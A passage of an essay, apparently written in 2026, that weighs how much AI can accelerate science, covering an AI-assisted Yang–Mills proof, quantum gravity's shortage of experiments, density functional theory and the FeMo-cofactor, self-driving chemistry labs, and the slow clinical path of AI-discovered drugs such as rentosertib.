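An OpenAI system proved that one does, for the version that contains only the particles that carry the force. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted it in November, after Lean had checked a formal version. The committee admitted that it needed AI to digest the code and didn't fully understand the proof. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, although some critics say that the official wording rules out this "weak" kind of existence. The other half is to prove that there is a mass gap, meaning that massless gluons combine into particles with mass.

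Most physicists cared little about a proof for Yang–Mills theory. Karch called it tidying up for people who are fussy about mathematics. Physicists had accepted the theory long ago because it matched experiments, and a proof could not improve that match.

The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could discover the next theory. OpenAI's system started with a specific theory to study and a definition of success, and mathematicians had sketched a route in the 1980s. Someone looking for a new law of nature has to choose between theories that may all be consistent. Marcela Carena, who runs Canada's Perimeter Institute, says that a theory can be free of contradictions and still not describe nature (Чанг, 2026, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, translated from The New York Times by the Russian site InoSMI).

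Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist, thinks physicists' indifference to rigorous mathematics is out of date. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons), he argues that they ignored it partly because it was slow, and that AI has made it fast. Once someone has defined a theory rigorously enough to write it in Lean, AI can practise on it and may prove things about it that physicists want to know.

### Quantum gravity and the missing experiment

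General relativity explains gravity as the bending of space and time by matter. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places at once. Each theory has passed every test so far, but general relativity has no rule for the gravity of something that is in two places. Physicists can apply quantum mechanics to gravity as they do to the other forces, and they get sensible answers at low energies. At very high energies, new infinities keep appearing in the calculations, and removing each one takes another constant that physicists would have to measure. The list of constants never ends, so the theory predicts almost nothing at those energies.

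The trouble becomes severe near the *Planck energy*,

E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 GeV.

Here ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects, c is the speed of light and G is the strength of gravity. A GeV is a little more than the energy stored in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator ever built, collides protons at 13,600 GeV, so the Planck energy is about 10^15 times higher.

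Quantum effects of gravity between particles of energy E have a strength of roughly (E/E_P)², where E_P is the Planck energy. At the LHC that is about 10^−30, far too small to detect. With the same magnets, a collider's energy is proportional to its radius. The LHC's radius is 4.3 km, so a collider that reached the Planck energy would need a radius of about 400 light-years.

Theories that differ only near the Planck energy therefore agree about everything anyone has measured, so the choice between them is measurement-limited, at least for now. String theory, the most popular candidate, replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings. By a common estimate it allows about 10^500 different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. Karch says the field has plenty of ideas but is short of experiments.

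A paper from late November may be an early example of what will follow. In it, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, proposed a new quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He had developed parts of it with GPT-6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens, or fragments of text. Physicists who read the paper objected that he had postponed or assumed the hardest steps, such as showing that the theory gives back ordinary gravity at large scales, though some people online had announced that AI had found the theory of everything. Experts will have to debate these objections point by point. Even if they accept every step, they'll have another consistent theory but still no way to test it.

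Some disputes about quantum gravity don't need an experiment, though. Von Hippel points out that every candidate theory is controversial for mathematical reasons too. String theorists believe the different versions of string theory are all one theory, and others doubt it. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which builds space out of discrete pieces, think it can produce a world like ours, while critics think its space and time would crumple. If someone could state these theories as precise axioms, a proof might settle such disputes.

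Two results that Anthropic announced in November are small steps of this kind, though neither directly describes the universe we live in. Stephen Hawking and Don Page had shown in 1983 that in a certain imaginary universe, hot gas suddenly gives way to a black hole above a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change through a matching quantum theory that has no gravity. Researchers had known since 2003 which calculation would show whether the change was also sudden in the quantum theory, but it was too laborious for anyone to finish. Claude finished it, with several copies working through each step separately and comparing results, and found that the change is sudden. In the second result, Claude found an exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with only two dimensions of space.

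Much depends on how many candidate theories this work can eliminate. If only one consistent theory can contain the particles and forces we know, a good enough mathematician could find it without a giant collider. If thousands survive, proofs alone will never identify the right one. Von Hippel is doubtful for a different reason. He regards quantum gravity as a matter of "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which unwelcome consequences a physicist will accept, and technical skill doesn't settle that.

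### How far can a little data go?

The best historical argument for optimism is Einstein himself. He had very little new data when he completed general relativity in 1915. He started from a contradiction between two accepted theories, since Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance and special relativity forbids any influence faster than light. He also relied on the old observation that all objects fall in the same way. One known anomaly then helped confirm the result. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little more each century than Newton's theory allows. General relativity gives an extra shift per orbit of

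6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²),

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, which matches the anomaly. Astronomers had known about it since 1859. The evidence had been available for over 50 years, waiting for somebody to explain it.

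Quantum gravity also starts from a contradiction between two accepted theories, so perhaps a stronger reasoner could repeat the feat. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea much further in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. Its characters receive a few images from another universe, spend years thinking about each one, and work out that universe's physics. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

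He doesn't say that the superintelligence would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. It could think of general relativity, but it couldn't tell from the apple's motion alone that the theory was right. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while each pixel of the video might cover a millimetre.

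Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. For two theories A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if A is true) / (chance of the data if B is true).

The main problem is finding data that distinguishes between the possibilities, rather than collecting enough of it. Singling out one universe from 10^500 takes about 1,660 bits of information, and a single photograph holds far more than that. But if A and B predict the same photograph, it is equally likely under both, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them, even for an advanced AI.

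That leaves the odds a reasoner gives each theory before seeing the data, where a good reasoner might favour the simpler or more natural theory. Einstein trusted this kind of judgement, but it can mislead. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival theory of gravity that was also consistent with special relativity. It described gravity with one number at each point of space and time, whereas Einstein's needed ten, so many people would call it simpler. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift in the wrong direction and that starlight would pass the Sun without bending. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and it matched Einstein's prediction. Einstein then spent about 30 years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, guided mostly by mathematical elegance, and never found one that worked.

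Yudkowsky's more general point, that people use only a small part of the information in what they observe, is harder to dismiss. In 1998, Giovanni Amelino-Camelia and colleagues suggested testing some ideas about quantum gravity with bursts of gamma rays from distant galaxies. Suppose that the fine structure of space slows a photon, a particle of light, by a tiny fraction E/E_P. No laboratory could detect that, but the delay builds up over a long journey. In 2009, the Fermi space telescope caught a photon with an energy of 31 GeV that had travelled for about seven billion years. The predicted delay is

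(31 / 1.2 × 10^19) × 7 billion years ≈ 0.6 seconds,

or about one second after allowing for the expansion of the universe. The photon arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, which counts against a delay that large. So a telescope tested an effect at the Planck scale without any need for a collider 400 light-years across. The test was limited, because many versions of quantum gravity predict no such delay. But somebody had to think of it, and there may be other tests like it that nobody has thought of yet.

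Old collider data probably offers less. Physicists already have machine-learning methods that search for any unexpected pattern of collisions, and in at least one simulated test such a method came close to the best possible performance. Bunches of protons also cross inside the LHC about 40 million times a second, but each large detector keeps data from only a few thousand of those crossings, so a superintelligence couldn't reanalyse the rest.

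### Experiments that AI designs

Even if AI can't replace measurements by thinking, it may help design instruments that make new ones possible. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an AI system called Urania to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Such a detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves down long tunnels and measures tiny differences between them when they return. Urania starts from a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and other parts, and adjusts all of them at once to improve the detector's simulated sensitivity. It found dozens of designs, some of them very strange, that outperformed the best human designs in simulation.

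One design for LIGO, the American detector, added a ring about three kilometres long in which light circulates before it is measured. It took the researchers months to understand why this reduced the noise. Adhikari has estimated that the ring would have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start. A detector that reaches 10% to 15% further covers about a third to a half more space, so it should detect proportionally more collisions.

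Designing such a detector is limited mostly by computing power, because physicists trust their models of lasers and mirrors and know what they want to improve. AI should therefore become very good at it. Someone still has to pay for the detector and build it, and Smidt (2026) notes that what engineers can build limits which questions physicists can test.

The most promising experiments on quantum gravity may be small. In 2017, two groups proposed placing two tiny objects side by side, each in a superposition of two locations, and checking whether gravity alone could link their quantum states. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity obeys quantum mechanics, but it would hardly help physicists choose between string theory and its rivals, since nearly all of them predict it. The experiment is extremely difficult because a single stray air molecule can ruin the superposition.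 Better reasoning might save decades by finding a design that is easier to carry out.

### What physicists expect

The physicists whom Kagan-Kans interviewed disagree about how long people will keep the creative part of the work. Schwartz is certain that by summer 2027 AI will do most of the creative steps and write whole papers by itself. A year after that, he says, people won't understand what it is doing. He had sounded more cautious on a panel that Physics World covered, where he said AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade. Raju thinks AI will keep doing the calculations and people the thinking for at least a few months, and he doesn't know what comes after that. Some physicists have told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that their field is six to twelve months behind mathematics.

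That last estimate seems about right for calculations and perhaps for proofs. It makes less sense for quantum gravity, where, as Harlow says, there is no Lean certificate for the correct theory. Even if Schwartz is right about every paper AI will write, Karch could still be right that the field lacks experiments.

The physicists in Kagan-Kans's piece also differ on whether they would want the answer from a machine. Schwartz would accept the end of human physics in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity. Juan Maldacena, a leading black hole theorist, doesn't mind who finds it as long as people can still understand it. Harlow says he probably wouldn't look at the result and would play the piano in a bar instead.

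## Why is chemistry hard when its basic laws are known?

Physicists can't yet test which theory of quantum gravity is right, but chemists have had the right equation since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published it. It describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules. In 1929, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that scientists now knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the difficulty was in solving the equations. They are still hard to solve for most molecules. Even when a calculation shows that a substance should be stable, chemists have to find a way to make it.

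### Counting configurations

Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, and each orbital has room for two electrons, one with its spin up and one with its spin down. Take a molecule with n orbitals that matter for its chemistry and n electrons to put in them, half with each spin. There are C(n, n/2) ways to choose which orbitals the spin-up electrons occupy, and as many for the spin-down electrons. The number of configurations is therefore

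C(n, n/2)²,

which is about 3 × 10^10 for 20 orbitals and 4 × 10^30 for 54. Montgomery and Mazziotti (2018), in *Strong Electron Correlation in Nitrogenase Cofactor, FeMoco*, give 10^29 for 54 orbitals, because they count only combinations in which the spins cancel out.

The molecule's true state is a weighted mixture of all these configurations, and an exact solution has to find every weight. The weights for 20 orbitals fit on an ordinary hard disk, but those for 54 would need millions of times all the data storage on Earth. Each extra orbital multiplies the count by about four, so a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only five more. The largest exact calculation known to DePrince, Yang and Li (2025) was their own, reported in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*. It covered just over 10^15 configurations of a single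 magnesium atom, which has 12 electrons, and ran on 1,500 computer nodes for more than eight hours.

### Density functional theory

Most chemists avoid the configurations altogether. In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a molecule's lowest energy depends only on its electron density, meaning how much of the electrons' charge there is at each point in space. An exact description of 100 electrons is a function of 300 coordinates, but their density is a function of three. In *density functional theory* (DFT), the lowest energy is

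E = min over ρ of { ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }.

Here ρ is the density and V describes the pull of the atomic nuclei. F accounts for the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and is the same for every molecule. Nobody has a quick and exact way to compute F, so chemists approximate part of it. The amount of computation then grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so twice as many electrons take eight times as much computation.

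A quick exact method for F probably doesn't exist. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) showed that such a method could be used to quickly solve every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) found that the problem is still NP-complete in the worst case after one approximates the hard part. But these worst cases are built from electrons in specially designed fields, and Schuch and Verstraete point out that chemists usually need much less accuracy than their theorem assumes.

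What chemists usually want is an error below 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. Breaking a bond between carbon and hydrogen takes about 100 kcal/mol, so this may sound fussy. But the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. If a calculation gets the barrier wrong by an amount x, it gets the speed wrong by a factor of

e^(x/RT),

where RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted speed about fivefold.

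Over 60 years, researchers wrote hundreds of approximations by hand. Microsoft's Skala learned one from about 400,000 energy differences, most of them computed with slower and more accurate methods. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the standard approximations. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the formula above to each approximation's error on reaction barriers.

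| Approximation | Error on 55 sets of general tests (kcal/mol) | Error on reaction barriers (kcal/mol) | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | 7.3 | 7.0 | about 140,000-fold |
| B3LYP | 6.4 | 5.1 | about 5,500-fold |
| ωB97M-V | 3.2 | 1.3 | about 9-fold |
| Skala | 2.8 | 1.8 | about 19-fold |

Skala runs nearly as fast as r²SCAN, while approximations of the same type as B3LYP and ωB97M-V take several times longer. It roughly matches the accuracy of the best methods in this table in about the time the least accurate ones take. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol, or 1.23 if the test includes molecules whose state mixes several important configurations. Skala is still less accurate for those molecules because accurate training data for them are hard to compute. It lets chemists skip the most demanding calculation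 mainly when that calculation has already been done, using other methods, for similar molecules.

Learned force fields need even less computation. They predict energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without computing anything about electrons, and they usually learn from millions of DFT results. *DPA4* (2026) reports an average error of 9.4 meV (about 0.22 kcal/mol) per atom relative to DFT, on a collection of 118 million DFT calculations. But DFT's own errors in the energy of forming a compound are typically tens of meV per atom, according to *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026). *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) therefore argues that a force field only needs to match DFT as closely as careful DFT calculations match one another. In *ILMlip* (2026), a learned force field predicted the melting points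 of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 °C, and some of that error came from the DFT data it had learned from.

### The nitrogenase centre

Some soil bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants need. The reaction happens at FeMo-co, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, sulphur and carbon. In 2016, researchers proposed calculating the cluster's lowest energy as a task for future quantum computers, and modelled the cluster with 54 orbitals.

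That model was much too easy to solve. Li, Li and Dattani (2018) reported in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* that it didn't represent the real cluster. It lacked the unpaired electrons that make FeMo-co difficult. Garnet Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who worked on that study, writes in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* that standard methods could solve the model in a few hours on a laptop. The count of 4 × 10^30 configurations was therefore almost no guide to the model's difficulty.

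The replacement has 76 orbitals and 113 electrons, which gives about 4 × 10^35 configurations. In January 2026, Chan's group estimated its lowest energy to about 1 kcal/mol on ordinary computers. The total is about 14 million kcal/mol, so this is an accuracy of one part in 14 million. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, describe how they did it:

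1. They listed the plausible starting points. There are 35 patterns of spin, 18 ways to share out the extra electrons among the iron atoms and 125 choices of orbital for them, which makes 78,750.
2. They ranked these with a cheap method, kept 840 and ranked those again with better ones.
3. They applied their most accurate methods to the last three candidates.

Two different methods gave estimates about 0.6 kcal/mol apart, but both extrapolated from less accurate calculations. The lowest energy that the group strictly proved possible is almost 9 kcal/mol above the estimate. Agreement between methods matters because a single method can be wrong. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, found that published energies for another enzyme, calculated with one of the methods Chan's group used, were too high by up to 20 kcal/mol.

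Some quantum-computing researchers have accepted the result. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses both FeMo-co models to compare designs, and no longer as evidence that quantum computers could do something ordinary ones can't. Koh and colleagues are more cautious about FeMo-co, where the cost comparison still depends on the method and extrapolation used. For the six other systems they studied, ordinary computers were cheaper even if a quantum computer cost only $7,000 an hour.

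Chan's group succeeded largely because they realised that FeMo-co has many competing states, each fairly simple, so the hard part was picking the right one. Progress had seemed to depend on compute, but it depended partly on intelligence too. In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), Whitfield objects that 20 years of work on one molecule may not transfer to others. The result also covers only the enzyme at rest. The reaction probably has about eight steps, and chemists struggle to isolate what forms along the way.

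### Making what the computer predicts

Large databases each list about 100,000 compounds that DFT predicts to be stable, meaning that their atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into other known or predicted compounds. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of these a laboratory can make. At the University of Florida, the team tried to make 34 candidates, each containing three elements, by melting the elements together with an electric arc. They then identified the products with X-rays.

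| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version or similar blend | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Only three of the first six were previously unreported compounds. Two were already in the literature, and the sixth was closely related to a known compound.

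The disordered cases arise because similar atoms can swap places in a crystal, and heat favours the disorder, whereas DFT calculations assign each element its own sites. If two elements share a set of sites equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV, while many of the predicted compounds were stable by less than 20 meV per atom.

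Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so some of the compounds that failed might form by another route. Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that stayed within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted. Another, on sulphides and selenides, made none of 15. If the first project succeeded because chemists knew that family well, an AI with better chemical judgement could save a lot of laboratory time.

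A recipe for a material depends on much more than the energy of the final crystal. Barium titanate, a common electronic ceramic, is stable, and factories make it from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide. But a different compound forms along the way, and it has to react with the remaining titanium dioxide before the product is pure. Containers can react with their contents, and zinc boils away at 907 °C. Impurities can also mislead the people measuring the result. Physicists found that copper sulphide impurities caused the sudden drop in resistance that had made LK-99 look like a superconductor. Heat is also harder to remove at larger scales. A reactor ten times as wide, deep and tall generates a thousand times the heat but has only a hundred times the surface to lose it through.

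### Robots and the argument over what was new

The best-known attempt to automate this work is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray patterns, while software interprets the patterns and chooses another recipe if one fails. In 2023, its builders reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues recount that a group led by Leeman re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. The group thought about two thirds were probably known, disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the ordered targets.

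The A-Lab team rechecked the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues stand by 36 of the 40 successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, and explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days.

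That is 63%, compared with 9% for the Florida team's three new compounds out of 34, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the A-Lab counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes and the Florida team didn't. The A-Lab showed that robots can make many inorganic compounds with little help, but it is weak evidence that AI can discover new ones. An X-ray pattern from a powder is a less reliable check than it first seemed, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can look much alike.

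*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes this dispute from the one over GNoME, Google DeepMind's huge list of predicted crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that these crystals were new, credible and useful at the same time.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab for materials that air would spoil, which earlier self-driving laboratories couldn't handle. The A-Lab has also reacted every possible pair from a set of 46 starting materials, for a total of 1,035 reactions. *The Precursor Genome* presents the results as a dataset, because no large, consistent record of such reactions and their outcomes existed.

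### Same model, different data

A small experiment by Pires and colleagues shows how much such data can matter. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a cheap, non-toxic material that nobody had tried in a solar cell and that a laboratory could make. With web search alone, the model took a minute to propose a compound already discussed in the literature, with a recipe adapted from one for a related compound.

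They then gave the same model their database of calculated crystals and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. It first picked SrSnS₂, but dropped it because the best reaction for making it releases only 6 meV per atom, too little to keep the atoms in order in a hot furnace. After four minutes and 20 seconds, it had chosen Sr₂ZnP₂ and written a plan covering the ingredients, crucible, heating and impurities to look for.

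The model's intelligence was the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the data and tools. But each answer came from a single run, and Pires and colleagues checked the proposed material with further calculations, not in a laboratory. Their reaction table also makes some wrong predictions, such as that strontium sulphide doesn't react with water. Ranking recipes by energy released did worse than chance at picking the ones chemists use, because the most energetic reactions often involve ingredients that nobody would handle in air.

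### What nobody has written down

Some of the knowledge that chemists and engineers rely on isn't in any database. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it. Each employee has a few tricks, often without noticing them, and only the whole company can make the mirror. He says China would have stolen the blueprint by now if a blueprint were enough.

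His other example is refining rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. They are so chemically similar that each step separates them only a little. Even if each step doubled the ratio of one metal to another, going from an equal mixture to 99.99% purity would take 14 steps, and a refinery has to keep the conditions right at every step. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do this cheaply.

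Smith thinks AI could capture such knowledge. A refinery in another country could give its workers smart glasses and sensor gloves and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes, and the plant would keep those that worked. Smith says this would depend on handling a lot of data quickly rather than on raw intelligence.

The proposal is plausible, but Smith cites no plant that has tried it. Recording its own workers would show an American refinery only what its less experienced staff already do, so it would have to rediscover the Chinese refiners' other techniques by experiment. It could do that faster than they did, and intelligence probably matters more here than Smith allows. Suppose 15 settings might affect purity, and each can be high or low. Testing every combination would take 32,768 trials, but a well-designed set of 16 can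 estimate the effect of each setting, as long as the settings don't interact much.

### When a better calculation could replace an experiment

Computers could answer some questions that now need a laboratory. Pires and colleagues asked their agent whether another compound of barium, zirconium and sulphur might exist, and it found Ba₄ZrS₆ in a database. But the same calculations imply that Ba₂ZrS₄, which chemists have already made, shouldn't be stable. The reaction that would settle which compound is stable releases 18 meV per atom, while the typical error for sulphides is 83 meV per atom, so the agent suggested running the reaction. If a learned functional cut the error to a few meV per atom, calculations could probably settle the question without an experiment.

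Finding a recipe by computer is much harder, even when the energies are known exactly. A simulation of moving atoms advances about 10^−15 seconds at a time, so simulating an hour in a furnace takes about 3.6 × 10^18 steps. At a million steps a second, that would take more than 100,000 years. Some methods skip the long stretches in which nothing happens, and AI may well find better ones, but for most new solids it is still quicker to heat the powder and see what forms.

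## How much of biology has to wait for experiments and trials?

Chemists often learn within days whether a furnace has made the compound they wanted, but someone who designs a medicine may wait ten years to learn whether it helps patients. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the usual time from identifying a target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on) to approval at 10 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years in human trials. How much of that time AI can save depends on what the time is spent on.

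### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib is a useful drug to follow because AI chose its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed the pill to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. The company's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue and picked out an enzyme called TNIK, then generated and refined molecules that might block it. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this work took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

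The drug then had to pass through trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after Insilico identified the target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. The later dates in this table come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

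| Step | Approximate time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 18 months | Thought, with some laboratory work |
| Preparing for the first human test | 12 months | Laboratory and animal studies |
| Phase 1, phase 2a and planning phase 3 | 4½ years | Organising trials and waiting for results |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 to October 2029 | Recruiting patients, then a year of treatment |
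| Regulators' review | Up to a year | Officials checking the evidence |

One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, if all goes well. That would be about 2030, or 11 years after Insilico identified the target. So a drug that AI discovered about three times faster than usual would still take about as long as an ordinary drug to reach approval.

Biology accounts for little of the time that drug trials take. Patients took rentosertib for 12 weeks in phase 2a and will take it for a year in phase 3. That is about 15 months of treatment in roughly eight years of human testing. Much of the rest goes on finding patients, signing up hospitals, analysing results and raising money. Generate Biomedicines, which is testing an AI-optimised antibody for severe asthma, treated its first phase 3 patient in January 2026 and doesn't expect to finish recruiting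 until the first half of 2028.

AI cannot make a year of treatment pass faster, however intelligent it is. Trial recruitment could go much faster, but it is limited mostly by hospitals, rules and patients' willingness to join.

### Designing proteins

AI has improved most at the early steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that used to need specialised biology models. In the main experiment, described by 羅 (2026) in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit. A specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, other specialised models helped choose the best candidates,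 and a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them.

Of those, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for the inflammatory protein IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. GPT-6.2 did much better when it rewrote the sequences of proteins whose structures already worked. For one target, 75 of 88 new versions bound, and for a set of antibodies, 128 of 182 did. For the cancer target PD-1, however, only 8 of 59 bound.

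A hit rate of 11% is very good at this stage because failures are cheap. A laboratory has to make about nine designs to get one that binds, and the DNA for a protein of 100 amino acids typically costs around $30. The odds are not very different for drugs that enter phase 1, 7.9% of which are eventually approved, but a failed drug can take years and cost many millions of dollars.

Binding is also only the first step. 羅 notes that the tests didn't cover whether the proteins bind only to their target in the body, stay stable, have the intended effect on living cells or are safe to use.

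### AI-discovered drugs in patients

Rentosertib has the most interesting results so far, because both its target and its molecule were new. In the phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. A drug that improves breathing in this disease would be a big advance, since existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups of about 18, and the margins of error around the two averages overlapped. The phase 3 trial, with about 320 patients, should give a much clearer answer.

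The drug nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill from Takeda for psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects to decide on it in early 2027. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulations as well as machine learning. Its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", though newspapers may well call it the first AI drug.

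Zasocitinib's success is good evidence that computers can help to design an excellent molecule, but biologists already knew that blocking its target, a protein called TYK2, would help treat psoriasis. The FDA had approved another TYK2 drug for the disease in 2022.

Other candidates have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited benefit, and BenevolentAI's lead drug, which didn't work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial. DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, looked safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. Exscientia gave up its cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that drugs with the same target do little for patients. A better-designed molecule wouldn't have saved the project, because the doubt was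 about the target.

The totals fit this pattern. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, while the success rate in phase 2 was only about 40%, on an even smaller sample. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule's own properties, such as whether it is safe and how long it stays in the blood, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI drugs have done about as well as ordinary ones in that phase.

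Even the advantage in phase 1 is uncertain. With only 24 drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%, a range that includes the FDA's figure of about 70% for all drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another objection, from Bender and colleagues, that most AI projects have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

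*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but that this search was never the expensive part of drug development or the part where most drugs fail. That seems right about the drugs tested so far, but most of them came from AI systems several years older than today's. Trials are so slow that nobody will know for years how well 2026 models choose targets.

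### Going faster or choosing better

If discovery takes four years out of ten, making it instant leaves six, so the whole process is

10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

times faster. With the figures above, about 4.5 years for discovery and 8.3 for trials, the gain is only about 1.5 times. For cancer drugs, whose trials take 10.8 years on average, it is about 1.4.

Choosing better drugs could do more. The FDA says that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. Taking 27% for the last, the share that passes all three is

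0.70 × 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 6%.

If AI could raise the success rate in phase 2 to 60%, the share would be

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.27 ≈ 11%.

Companies would then need to start trials of about nine drugs for each one that succeeds, instead of 16.

Instant discovery brings every drug forward by four years, but the number of new drugs each year still depends on how many enter trials and how many pass. A higher pass rate gives patients nearly twice as many drugs each year from the same number entering trials. It also costs more, because 42 of every 100 drugs would go on to the large phase 3 trials instead of 23. Drugs aimed at better targets would probably do better in phase 3 too, so the 11% estimate may be too low.

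There is some evidence that the pass rate depends on information available before a trial. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times more likely to succeed if human genetics supported their target, for instance because people with an unusual version of the target's gene get the disease more often. Anyone could have used much of that evidence earlier, so Phase 2 failures are partly a problem of reasoning. But many diseases have little genetic data, and even a better reasoner would soon run out of it.

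### Why cells resist prediction

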